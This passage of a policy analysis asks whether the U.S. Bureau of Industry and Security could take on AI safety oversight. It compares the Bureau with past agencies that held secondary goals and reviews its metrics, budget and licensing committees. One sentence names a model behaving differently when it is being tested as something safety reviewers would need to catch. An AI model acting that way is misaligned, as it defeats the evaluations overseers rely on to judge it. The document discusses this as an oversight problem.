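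The Coast Guard also shifted effort to civilian emergencies. According to a press account that Cuéllar cites, it rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and rescue hours that year came close to their old level. Hours for environmental protection rose from 2,949 in 2009 to 29,039 in 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, then fell to 4,682 in 2011. Crews could switch quickly because several missions used the same boats, helicopters and basic skills. Chip investigations and model testing do not overlap in this way.

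Security missions also compete with each other. Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026) reports that the hours the Coast Guard spent intercepting migrants rose by 66 percent between 2021 and 2023, which hurt drug interdiction. Of the 80 cutters it sent to a Caribbean operation from 2022 to 2024, 38 came from other missions. By then it was also short of sailors and working ships. MacLeod (2026), a GAO director, told Congress in *Coast Guard* that the agency had generally missed both its drug and its migrant goals from 2015 to 2024. A shortage of ships can hurt a mission even if everyone in charge wants it to succeed.

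### The law that protected the older missions

According to Cuéllar, a bipartisan group in Congress tried and failed to protect the Coast Guard's environmental and safety work by keeping the agency out of the new Department of Homeland Security. But Congress included section 888 in the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Preserving Coast Guard mission performance*, keeps the Coast Guard as a distinct entity whose head reports directly to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It also bars the Secretary from diverting the Coast Guard's ships and missions to the principal use of other parts of the department.

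The central clause forbids the Secretary to "substantially or significantly reduce" the Coast Guard's missions or its capability to perform them. The Secretary may waive this for up to 90 days by certifying to Congress that there is a clear, compelling and immediate need. But the section does not define a significant reduction or set a baseline year. Much of the change had also happened before the Coast Guard joined the department in March 2003. Fisheries hours were lowest in fiscal year 2002, almost 38 percent below the old level, and a ban on later reductions did not require anyone to restore them. Cuéllar argues that the Act still left the Secretary enough power to dilute the civilian missions.

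Section 888 required the inspector general to review all the missions every year, with particular attention to the civilian ones. Many of the figures above come from those reviews. Congress repealed the requirement in 2014. According to a library record, the DHS Office of Inspector General ended the reviews with fiscal year 2013.

The section may have helped. Fisheries hours recovered, and by 2011 the Coast Guard budgeted nearly equal shares for civilian and security missions. But the sense of emergency had also faded by then, so these figures don't show how much the section contributed. A similar clause for AI safety work at the Bureau would be weaker still, because a new duty has no past level of effort to preserve. Congress would have to set a required level itself, such as a minimum number of staff.

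### Did politicians want the older missions to shrink?

President George W. Bush first opposed creating a Department of Homeland Security, then proposed one far larger than anyone else had suggested. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that he partly wanted to avoid losing a major fight in Congress, but that the more important reason was the merger's effect on work that had little to do with security. The department absorbed 22 agencies, several of which regulated business or protected the environment. If the president gave them new security duties without new money, they would have to take resources from their older work, some of which the administration was happy to see weakened. Cohen and colleagues think the merger damaged homeland security too.

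The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The administration pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its aides warned of security risks. Lawmakers and agency staff understood that the older duties were in danger. The White House promised that the merger would cost nothing extra, and was willing to consider including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Cohen and colleagues find these choices hard to explain unless the White House wanted to affect the older duties, but they leave open how far the president and his advisers consciously planned that effect.

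The Coast Guard fits this account only in part. Its budget grew by nearly a third in real terms between 2001 and 2003, and its crews began leaving the fishing grounds months before Bush proposed the department in June 2002. The attacks explain that first shift better than the merger does. Politics may explain more of why some civilian missions still had not recovered after the alarm had passed. Those missions had opponents as well as supporters, and Cuéllar describes how the cruise industry made political contributions and worked to restrain the Coast Guard's enforcement.

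An administration that disliked AI regulation could do something similar by assigning safety to a busy agency and letting the agency neglect it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a case where the agency meant to do the work but had too much else to do. The budget would be the clearest sign, because a president who wanted the safety work done would presumably ask Congress to fund it.

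### FEMA

For most of its history, FEMA had shifted between preparing for war and dealing with natural disasters. President Carter formed it in 1979 from several smaller agencies, and in the 1980s its leaders focused much of their effort on preparing for nuclear war. After FEMA's slow response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, James Lee Witt took over and made natural disasters its main task, and its reputation improved. *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow, 2006) notes that the agency's earlier interest in terrorism had been limited to domestic political radicals.

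In 2003 FEMA became part of a department whose priority was terrorism. Its director no longer reported directly to the president, another office handled most of the grants for terrorism preparedness, and many experienced managers left. An analysis from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also describes extra layers of bureaucracy with overlapping oversight. Nobody had a good measure of readiness, since an unprepared agency can look competent until a very large storm arrives. FEMA was not ready for Hurricane Katrina. In 2006 Congress gave FEMA back much of its preparedness work and protected its functions in language close to that of section 888.

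The merger cannot be the whole explanation. FEMA had also failed after Hurricane Andrew, when it was an independent agency. Its director in 2005 had little background in disaster management, and state and local officials also made serious mistakes. There is also no data on hours, like the Coast Guard's, to trace the change. The case is most useful as a warning about staff. If the people who know how to evaluate AI models leave a neglected safety office, the government could restore the office's powers quickly but still need years to rebuild it.

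### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission resembles the Commerce Department more closely, because it had to both help an industry and restrain it. It took over the wartime bomb program in 1947, and weapons remained its largest responsibility. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the Commission to encourage the new industry while protecting public health and safety. The commissioners could count the reactors utilities ordered and built. They had no comparable measure of safety, because serious accidents were so rare that a badly designed plant might run for decades without one.

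In 1961 the Commission put its regulatory staff under a separate director, but the same five commissioners still controlled both regulation and reactor development, and the officials who developed reactors kept control of safety research. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development from 1964, gave priority to a new type, the breeder reactor, over safety research on the water-cooled reactors that utilities were buying. The consequences became public in 1972 at hearings on emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core if it loses its normal water supply. Some of the Commission's own specialists testified that they doubted its standards.

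Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian plants, and a separate agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over weapons and reactor development. The split solved only part of the problem. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. The weapons plants still largely policed themselves. In 1989 FBI agents raided one of them, the Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado, on suspicion of environmental crimes.

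Historians disagree about how much the Atomic Energy Commission neglected safety. J. Samuel Walker, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's longtime historian, credited the earlier agency's regulatory staff with taking safety seriously, though the agency badly wanted nuclear power to succeed. On that view, the staff's intentions were good enough, and the problem was that their superiors had another reason to want a license issued. Commerce Department officials who want American chips and models to dominate the world market would be in a similar position to those superiors. One large difference is that the Atomic Energy Commission had developed much of the technology and employed many of the people who understood it best, whereas AI developers know far more about their models than the Bureau does.

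### The Army Corps of Engineers

The Army Corps of Engineers builds dams, levees and channels, and members of Congress long judged it by the projects it completed in their districts. The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on January 1, 1970, gave it a second duty. Like every other federal agency, it had to study and publish the environmental effects of its major projects before going ahead. Environmentalists regarded the Corps as one of their worst enemies, and few expected it to take the new duty seriously.

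In *Can Organizations Change?* (1979), the political scientists Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber examined what happened. They looked for new goals, a new structure, different projects and more open decision-making, and concluded that the Corps had changed substantially. It hired biologists and other environmental specialists, gave them their own units in its district offices, and brought opponents of its projects into the planning. It also became willing to turn developers down, and in 1976 it refused to let the Deltona Corporation fill large areas of mangrove swamp for houses at Marco Island, Florida.

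The most likely reason is that environmental groups could sue. In 1971 a federal judge stopped work on the Gillham Dam in Arkansas until the Corps had produced an adequate study. Engineers now needed biologists' work before they could build a dam, so the second goal became a condition of the main task. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was subject to the same law, at first read it very narrowly. It rewrote its procedures after a federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that this reading made a "mockery" of the Act. Since both agencies changed under pressure from judges, the courts probably mattered more than anything distinctive about the Corps.

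Critics have disputed how much the Corps changed. In 2000 Donald Sweeney, an economist at the Corps, accused his superiors of manipulating a study to justify larger locks on the upper Mississippi, and an Army investigation largely supported him. GAO found in 2005 that the Corps often failed to check whether developers who destroyed wetlands had created the replacements their permits required. This looks like a mild case of goal displacement, because a judge can demand to see a study but nobody has to check five years later whether the marsh has grown.

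The Bureau could copy part of this arrangement by refusing an allied company's license until someone had reviewed the company's safeguards, but it has no similar power over domestic training runs. Lawsuits would also be much harder to bring, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Bureau's decisions from the law citizens normally use to challenge federal agencies. With little threat of a lawsuit, officials who wanted to approve a shipment might treat the review as a formality.

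### The Navy's reactor program

In the Navy's reactor program, safety was hardly a second goal, because an accident could kill the crew, strand the ship in wartime and persuade foreign governments to close their ports to the fleet. Hyman Rickover, the officer who led the program from the late 1940s until 1982, had to put a reactor into a sealed hull with about a hundred sailors. He personally interviewed candidates for the program and kept representatives in the shipyards who reported to him. Examiners regularly tested crews at sea, and a crew that did badly could lose permission to run its reactor until it improved.

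The Navy says that none of its ships has had a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, but attributes neither loss to a reactor accident. The record is impressive, although much of the evidence is secret and comes from the program itself. Even in this program, which has every reason to care about safety, some sailors have met requirements on paper without doing the work. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks on the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it removed 34 sailors from the program for cheating on tests at a training site in South Carolina.

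Rickover's office belonged to both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so the Commission housed one of the government's most admired safety programs alongside the civilian program that Congress stopped it from regulating. Milton Shaw had worked for Rickover before he took over reactor development. A lack of skill or good intentions is therefore a poor explanation for what went wrong on the civilian side. Rickover was responsible for reactors that the Navy would operate, while the civilian officials wanted utilities to buy reactors and would not have to run them.

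The closest parallel in AI would be a military agency that trained and used its own models and would suffer if they failed. The Bureau does not train or use its own models. Its nearest equivalent to a naval reactor is the security of model weights, which also serves the goal of denying the technology to adversaries.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The Corps and the Navy succeeded in different ways, and neither depended on a good measure of safety or environmental quality.

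| Case | Did the goal compete with other work? | Could outsiders enforce it? | How far it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard, civilian missions | Yes, for ships and crews | Weakly, under section 888 | Lost hours, but most measured results held up |
| FEMA, natural disasters | Yes, for money and attention | Hardly, before 2006 | Failed in 2005, and Congress then strengthened it |
| Atomic Energy Commission, reactor safety | Yes, since safety could delay new plants | On the environment, through the courts | Congress moved it to a new agency |
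| Army Corps, environment | At first, but projects then depended on it | Yes, through the courts | Took hold in planning, less in later checks |
| Navy reactors, safety | Very little | Very little | Took hold |

Biber argues that an agency neglects a secondary goal when it interferes with the primary one and is hard to measure, which explains some of this. These conditions fit the Atomic Energy Commission well and the Navy tolerably well. The Corps is harder to fit, because environmental studies interfered with construction, but ignoring them came to interfere even more once a judge could stop the work. An outside party with the power to block an agency's main task can apparently make the agency pursue a second goal that conflicts with that task.

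Experts mattered too, but only where somebody had to listen to them. The Corps's projects could not proceed without studies by its biologists, and Rickover's representatives could go directly to the people in charge. The Atomic Energy Commission's specialists on reactor cooling had no such power and had to wait for a public hearing. This suggests asking whether an AI safety reviewer at the Bureau could stop a shipment or a training run. A reviewer who could only advise would be in much the same position as the cooling specialists.

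A law that declares a goal important is not enough to make an agency pursue it. The Coast Guard had such a law in section 888, and the Atomic Energy Commission had one in the 1954 Act, which told it to protect public safety. A crisis can quickly shift resources toward a goal, but a later crisis can shift them away again.

Five cases cannot establish any of this firmly. Four yes-or-no conditions (fit with the main task, outside enforcement, experts with authority, steady political support) can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations do not appear here. The cases are also not independent. The Coast Guard and FEMA went through the same merger after the same attacks, and the two nuclear programs shared an agency. All five are famous, and scholars knew the outcomes before they looked for causes. Scholars have plenty of evidence on failures that end in a flooded city or a congressional inquiry,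 but they may never study an agency that has quietly neglected a duty for thirty years.

The comparison with chips is also loose. None of the five agencies worked mainly by licensing exports, and only the Atomic Energy Commission had to judge the safety of a new technology that private companies wanted to sell. The controls on encryption software are legally closer to chip controls, but they had a different purpose. The Coast Guard's crowded schedule is the better warning if the Bureau's superiors mainly reward denying exports, and the Atomic Energy Commission is the better one if they mainly reward exports.

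## What the Bureau of Industry and Security counts and rewards

Whether the Coast Guard or the Atomic Energy Commission is the better warning depends on what the Bureau's superiors reward. The Bureau's mission, indicators and license decisions only partly fit the common assumption in the chip debate that its superiors reward denying exports. Its budget has fit that assumption better since 2025.

### Security and commerce in one mission

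According to GAO, the Bureau's mission is to "advance U.S. national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives" through effective export controls, compliance with treaties and the promotion of American technology leadership. These aims can conflict over a single order, and the mission includes no rule for choosing between them. A large sale of chips to a data center in the Persian Gulf earns money for an American company and keeps a Chinese competitor out, but it may give a Chinese tenant access to the chips.

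Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau under President Trump, describes its purpose in more protective terms. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee that the Bureau safeguards "the crown jewels of the American economy", meaning critical technology and supply chains. The people who fund the Bureau still see it as serving both trade and security. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* groups it with trade agencies that together help businesses "compete internationally, protect national security, and grow."

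Federal budget officials class part of the Bureau's money as defense and the rest as "other advancement of commerce." According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), defense-related work took 61 percent of its $191 million in fiscal year 2024 and would have taken 79 percent of the $303 million it requested for 2026. These categories are rough, since a review of a sensitive export counts as defense work even if it ends in approval.

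Some of the Bureau's work has nothing to do with exports. Under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, it investigates whether imports threaten national security, and presidents have used its findings to impose tariffs. In fiscal year 2023 it processed about 63,000 requests for exclusion from the steel and aluminum tariffs, compared with 37,943 applications for export licenses. Exclusion requests are usually much simpler than license applications, so they may not have taken more staff time. But the Bureau has opened more than a dozen new import investigations since then, and Kessler has asked for another $20 million to support them. A safety program would therefore be added to a longer list of duties than the argument about China implies.

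### Twelve indicators, none of them denials

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) reports on 12 performance indicators. Ten appear below. The other two are the number of surveys of the defense industry and the number of contacts meant to increase diversity among exporters.

| Indicator | Target for 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that reach other departments within nine days, if they must review them | 98% | 88% |
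| Export transactions completed under Commerce licenses and exceptions | 150,000 | 154,582 |
| Exporters trained through outreach | 25,000 | 28,113 |
| Seminar attendees who gave a high rating | 93% | 95% |
| Median time to issue rules agreed with other countries | 2 months | 2 months |
| Chemical weapons treaty declarations processed on time | 100% | 100% |
| Electronic export filings that comply with the regulations | 99% | 98% |
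| Enforcement reports for license reviews finished within ten days | 90% | 93% |
| End-use checks | 830 | 1,509 |
| Actions that deterred or prevented a violation, and cases that led to charges | 1,600 | 1,846 |

No indicator counts denials. Several reward speed or service to exporters, and the number of completed transactions rises when more licensed goods leave the country. The last two rows come closest to measuring denial, but both measure activity. An end-use check, in which an official verifies that a foreign buyer is genuine and uses the goods as promised, counts the same whether it finds nothing or exposes a shell company. Similarly, a warning letter counts as much as a prosecution.

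Most of the targets were also too easy to put much pressure on staff. The target of 830 end-use checks was lower than the result in any of the previous four years, including the worst of the pandemic. Officials marked the target for electronic filings as met, although the result was a point short. The nine-day limit was the exception, since the Bureau had not done better than 92 percent since 2019. Bohte and Meier found that Texas school districts manipulated their numbers under pressure, but the Bureau shows little sign of pressure on that scale. The more likely harm is that superiors learned little from the numbers. GAO similarly complained that the Bureau's workload figures did not show how long each activity took or how many people it required.

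Officials did report one result close to a measure of denial. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American shipments to Russia of newly controlled kinds of goods fell by 96 percent in number and 91.7 percent in value. But these figures were not among the 12 indicators, and they covered only direct exports. A later Senate investigation found American chips still reaching Russian weapons through other countries. For AI chips, a good measure of denial would have to estimate how much compute Chinese developers obtain from smugglers and rented data centers, which is much harder than reading customs records.

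The Bureau's 2026 request asked for the largest increase in the agency's history. In the enforcement chapter, the Bureau chose to list accomplishments such as more than 2,600 seizures, over 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries and the average penalties generated per agent. The request's table of contents lists no table of indicators.

### What license decisions can and cannot show

Officials can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. Returned applications are often incomplete or cover exports that need no license. In the years around 2020 the Bureau approved roughly 85 percent of all applications, denied one or two percent and returned the rest. Figures released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2023 cover harder cases, applications to supply Chinese companies on the Entity List. In the first quarter of 2022 officials processed 242 of these, approving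 192 (79 percent), denying 19 (8 percent) and returning 31 (13 percent).

The low denial rate that critics see as a rubber stamp could also come from a strict agency, because companies choose whether to apply. An application takes time and legal fees, so few companies will file one that they expect officials to refuse. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 companies are considering an export. For 900 of them, the buyer is well known, and officials would refuse 1 percent. For the other 100, the buyer is doubtful, and officials would refuse 90 percent. If all 1,000 apply, officials deny 99 applications, or 9.9 percent. If the 100 with doubtful buyers don't apply, officials deny 9 out of 900, or 1 percent, even though they are just as strict. A strict agency whose decisions are predictable could therefore deny a smaller share of applications than a lenient but unpredictable one.

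A comparison with Ukraine shows that the approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the Bureau is. Between the invasion and September 2023, the Bureau reviewed 920 applications for exports to Ukraine and approved 792, or 86 percent. Some of the other 128 may still have been pending. The government was trying to speed these goods to a country at war, yet the rate was only seven percentage points higher than for blacklisted Chinese companies. These figures do not show that the Bureau is strict, because they would be the same if officials approved nearly everything, and somebody would have to read the application files to find out.

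Officials can also restrict an export without denying it. They can leave an application pending, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on passing the goods to someone else. Conditions matter for AI safety because they are the most obvious way to require safeguards of an allied company. But GAO reported that Defense Department officials had identified seven licenses from which the Bureau removed conditions after an interagency committee had agreed to them. The Bureau acknowledged doing so for five. It said that the conditions on three of these repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that those on the other two covered items or uses that were not part of the application.

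These are respectable reasons, and seven licenses are very few among tens of thousands. But the Defense officials discovered the changes only because they happened to look up old licenses as precedents. A safety expert at another agency might write a condition into a license and never learn that the Bureau had removed it.

### Too lenient and too strict

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority finished a 90-day review of the Bureau in December 2023 and accused it of favoring companies over security. Senate Democrats reached a similar view a year later. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, put part of the blame on Congress, which had given the Bureau too little money and left it with computer systems dating from 2006. But it also accused the Bureau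 of failing to use the powers it had, rarely charging companies with knowing violations and imposing fines too small to change behavior.

The subcommittee's most relevant complaint for AI safety is that the Bureau did not require chipmakers' compliance programs to contain any particular elements or undergo outside review. The Bureau judged transactions and left companies to design their own procedures. A duty to limit reckless training would require it to oversee developers' internal procedures, because those are the source of the danger. The January 2026 rule for the H200 moved a little in this direction by requiring buyers to screen their own customers.

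Kessler agrees with the critics about the past, and told Congress that the Bureau was rubber-stamping licenses under Biden. Companies and their lawyers now complain of the opposite. *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), by Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that advises exporters, points out that the Bureau's latest budget request does nothing about the backlog of license applications. It also mentions reports that managers put some licenses on hold in 2025 and told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. The firm is not neutral, because its clients would gain from faster approvals.

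The complaint also has support from outside the industry. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), the Bureau's slow licensing, staff departures and lack of policy direction threatened the president's goal of selling many more American AI chips abroad.

Both sets of critics may be right. An understaffed office can approve ordinary applications that deserve a closer look and also delay the politically awkward ones for months. An office given a safety duty without the staff to carry it out would likewise accept most safety plans on trust and still keep developers waiting a long time for an answer.

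### Where the money and the posts have gone

GAO found that the Bureau's annual funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52 percent after inflation. Hardly any of the 182 posts added in those years went to licensing. Export Administration, the division that reviews license applications, had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it processed rose 53 percent in the decade to 2023. Applications per post rose from about 114 to about 174, though not everyone in the division handles licenses. Export Enforcement grew from 171 posts to 247. The November 2026 chip rule will probably lengthen the licensing queue, since it extends license requirements to five more countries, as Morrison Foerster notes.

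GAO recommended a long-term staffing plan, and the Commerce Department agreed. But in December 2025 the department told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to this recommendation or to three others, which concerned information for the reviewing departments and the handling of license conditions.

The largest block of new posts, 104 of the 182, went to an office that did not exist before 2022. It looks for foreign adversaries' technology in American communications and supply chains, and it wrote the rule that will keep Chinese and Russian software out of new passenger cars. GAO calls this a mission distinct from the Bureau's traditional work. The office is therefore some evidence against the prediction that a second duty will get too few resources, and it most likely succeeded because Congress gave it posts of its own. But it still looks for foreign adversaries, so the rest of the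 Bureau only had to accept a new kind of product, since the danger was already familiar. The office is also no longer growing. Kessler requested no increase for it in 2027, when enforcement would more than double.

The Bureau's budget has fluctuated since then. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, 10.5 percent of the total, and senators of both parties objected (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter, *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*). About three months later the administration asked for $303 million for 2026. Congress provided $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). For fiscal year 2027 the Bureau requested $450 million and 1,077 posts to "deny adversaries access to U.S. technologies," as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* (2026).

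Congress is now disputing how large the increase should be. The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 on May 13 for a bill that covers the whole Commerce Department and other agencies, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give the Bureau the full $450 million, as House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* confirms. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on November 12. That bill contains $414.2 million for the Bureau, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Even that would be 76 percent more than the Bureau received for 2026.

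Most of the new money would go to enforcement. Kessler's request would raise that division's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its posts from 299 to 669. Enforcement took 45 percent of the Bureau's budget in 2024 and would take 67 percent in 2027. The division does need more staff, because the Bureau's field agents each carry more than 20 cases, while FBI and Homeland Security agents who do similar work carry 6 to 10.

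The administration also argues that enforcement is profitable. In Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. According to the Bureau, agents have brought in an average of over $3.3 million each in penalties per year since 2012. Much of this came from a few very large cases, especially a $1.19 billion settlement with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2017. In fiscal year 2024 the Bureau collected about $11.5 million in civil penalties and criminal fines, or less than $80,000 for each of its roughly 150 investigators.

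Kessler's own comparison has a similar weakness. Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the Bureau had also imposed $303 million in fiscal year 2023, under Biden, nearly all of it on the disk-drive maker Seagate. Because one or two cases can change the total so much, penalties are a poor measure of how well the Bureau keeps chips from China. They are still very useful to cite at a budget hearing, and the multitask model suggests that the Bureau will therefore put more effort into work that brings in fines, which safety review does not.

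Contact with exporters, by contrast, has declined. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) adds that government training and outreach have slowed. Three years earlier, exporter training and seminar audiences' satisfaction were two of the Bureau's indicators. Evidently, political leaders can fairly quickly change what the Bureau rewards. Less contact would be a problem for a safety program, which would depend on developers to explain their models. But an agency with less contact is also less likely to adopt the companies' own practices as its standard, which was Selznick's worry.

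### Who could judge a training run?

The most likely candidates are the Bureau's engineers and scientists. In 2025 it had 33 technical staff who decided, for criminal and administrative cases, whether an item had needed a license. They also testify in court and help investigators obtain warrants. The Bureau asked for 19 more in its 2026 request, naming engineers, chemists and biologists, and for 38 more such posts in 2027.

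Some of these people could help with safety reviews. A chip engineer could work out how much compute a data center holds and whether a developer had described a training run honestly. A biologist could help judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would be useful to an attacker. But these tasks differ from judging whether a developer has looked hard enough for dangerous abilities, or whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The Bureau has also promised the new staff to its investigators, to keep the ratio at about one technical expert for every five agents. If it borrowed them for safety reviews, prosecutions would slow.

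The Bureau asked for AI specialists in its 2025 budget request, which included ten posts and $8.9 million for work under President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Three of the posts were in Export Administration and seven in the supply-chain office. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the 2026 request contained no such item. The Commerce Department employs people who test AI models, but they work outside the Bureau, at CAISI, a center that began as the US AI Safety Institute.

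The Bureau can oversee companies at home for reasons other than exports, as it already does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical companies must declare certain activities under the treaty, and the Bureau processes the declarations. In four of the five years to 2023, it reported processing all of them on time. A register of large training runs could work in much the same way. But this indicator measures only whether the paperwork was on time, and the Bureau could score just as well on a register of training runs without anyone judging whether the runs were safe.

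### How three allies arrange it

Like the United States, Britain and Japan license exports through a department responsible for trade. Britain's Export Control Joint Unit belongs to the Department for Business and Trade and includes staff from the foreign and defense ministries. Its criteria cover human rights, regional stability, British security and the risk of diversion. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promotes Japanese industry, issues licenses under a law that refers to international peace and security. In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes the decisions and the customs service handles the applications, under European Union rules that cover international commitments, foreign policy and the intended use of the goods. All three systems judge an export by its destination, buyer and likely use, much as the Bureau does. None has a general test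 for how carefully a developer trains a model at home, so moving the Bureau to a different department would probably not give it one.

### The main task in practice

One way to identify an agency's main task, in Wilson's sense, is to look at whom it hires and what it gives up when it is short of people. The Bureau is hiring criminal investigators, and engineers to support them, and it has cut back on training and advice for exporters. It is therefore fairly clear that the enforcement division's main task is to catch people who sent controlled goods to the wrong buyer, which is close to denial. The main task of licensing officers is to move a very large number of applications through a review by several departments, and they approve most of them.

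In both cases, officials judge single transactions, asking whether a particular item may go, or should have gone, to a particular party. Denial is uncommon, though the threat of it affects what companies try to sell. A safety requirement would fit this work if officials could attach it to a shipment and check it once, as with locks and access controls at a foreign data center. Supervising a developer through months of training would not fit, regardless of the president's view of China.

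The two divisions would also neglect safety for different reasons. An agent would set safety aside to pursue a case that might end in a large penalty. A licensing officer who found a developer's safety plan inadequate would improve none of the 12 indicators, and would worsen one if reading the plan delayed the application past its ninth day.

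## How departments bargain over chip controls

The Bureau's staff decide thousands of routine cases, but since 2025 cabinet secretaries and the president have made most of the important decisions about AI chips. They have sometimes disagreed. In November 2026 the treasury secretary complained on television that the Commerce Department had held up a measure for months, although his department and three other parts of the government wanted it. Departments would argue in the same way over a safety goal assigned to the Bureau.

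### Allison's models and their critics

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), the political scientist Graham Allison objected that students of foreign policy commonly explained a government's actions by its goals, as if it were a single person with a plan. He proposed two other ways to explain the same actions.

In the organizational-process model, a government is a loose collection of large organizations that work by routine. Leaders mostly choose among things these organizations already know how to do, and the organizations then do them in their usual way. Allison pointed out that Soviet crews in Cuba laid out missile sites as they did at home and at first did not camouflage them, so American analysts could recognize them from the air. One would expect this of crews following their routine, but it makes little sense as part of a secret plan.

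The governmental-politics model is the classic version of bureaucratic politics. In it, individual officials bargain with one another. Their jobs give them different concerns, and the result may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. Allison quoted the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit. He also described "action channels", the established routes by which a government takes a particular kind of action. The channel determines who takes part and who can delay the action, so an official who controls it may prevail even when outnumbered.

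The organizational-process model predicts that chip controls will reuse the Bureau's existing categories. The governmental-politics model predicts delay and compromise, with Commerce favoring sales and Defense favoring restriction.

The standard criticism of Allison is that he understated the president's power. Stephen Krasner, in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), argued that the president picks the department heads, decides which of them to listen to, and can take over any issue that matters enough. On this view, the secretaries' bargaining is mostly a contest to persuade the president. Krasner also thought the model made it too easy for presidents to escape blame, since voters cannot hold a bureaucracy responsible. Officials also often hold opinions that their jobs would not predict. During the missile crisis, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, argued for a blockade while the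 military chiefs wanted air strikes. Krasner's criticism is strongest when the president has a firm opinion, because departments have much more room to shape a policy that the president has approved only in general terms before turning to other matters.

### From a license application to the president

President Clinton set up the procedure for disputed license applications by executive order in 1995, and the Bureau's regulations still follow it.

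| Step | Who decides | How | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | The Bureau | Decides alone, returns the application or refers it | 9 days |
| Review | Defense, State and Energy | Each makes a recommendation, and silence counts as no objection | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce official | The chair decides after hearing the other departments | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries from the four departments | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
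| Export Administration Review Board | The four cabinet secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The president | Alone | 5 days to appeal, no limit to decide |

The limits add up to 90 days before a case reaches the president. But the time officials spend checking a foreign buyer or waiting for more information does not count, and the limits do not seem to force decisions. In 2025 current and former officials told The Wire China that tens of thousands of applications were stuck.

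Suppose an American company wants to ship chips to a data center in an allied country, and a specialist at the Energy Department worries that thieves could copy the models trained there. Energy recommends adding a security condition to the license, and Commerce disagrees. In the Operating Committee, the other departments can argue but usually do not vote, so the Commerce chair can rule against Energy. (They do vote on a few products, such as certain jet-engine technology.) Energy then has five days to appeal, in a letter from a Senate-confirmed official or someone acting in such a post. The specialist therefore has to interest a busy political appointee in one shipment within those five days. On appeal, Commerce has only one vote in four and can lose. Disputes rarely reach the cabinet secretaries.

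No body responsible for AI safety has a seat at any of these levels. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part without voting, and the Operating Committee may invite other agencies when a case concerns them. CAISI could give advice, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which would normally weigh that advice against its interest in chip sales before presenting a single position to the committee. The Energy Department comes closest to representing AI safety because its laboratories employ experts on nuclear and biological dangers, but its job in export licensing is to stop the spread of weapons. A department that recommends denying a license must also cite a basis in the statute and the regulations, and careless training of AI models does not in itself provide one.

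A president could probably add a seat to these committees without asking Congress. In 1996 Clinton gave the Justice Department a vote in them, but only on certain encryption products.

Another limit is that the procedure covers only license applications. The Bureau issues general rules and is-informed letters outside it, with no comparable timetable or vote, although other departments usually see important drafts. The decisions that caused the most trouble in 2025 and 2026 were not ordinary license disputes, so the departments' formal voting rights often did not apply.

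### The H20 and H200 reversals

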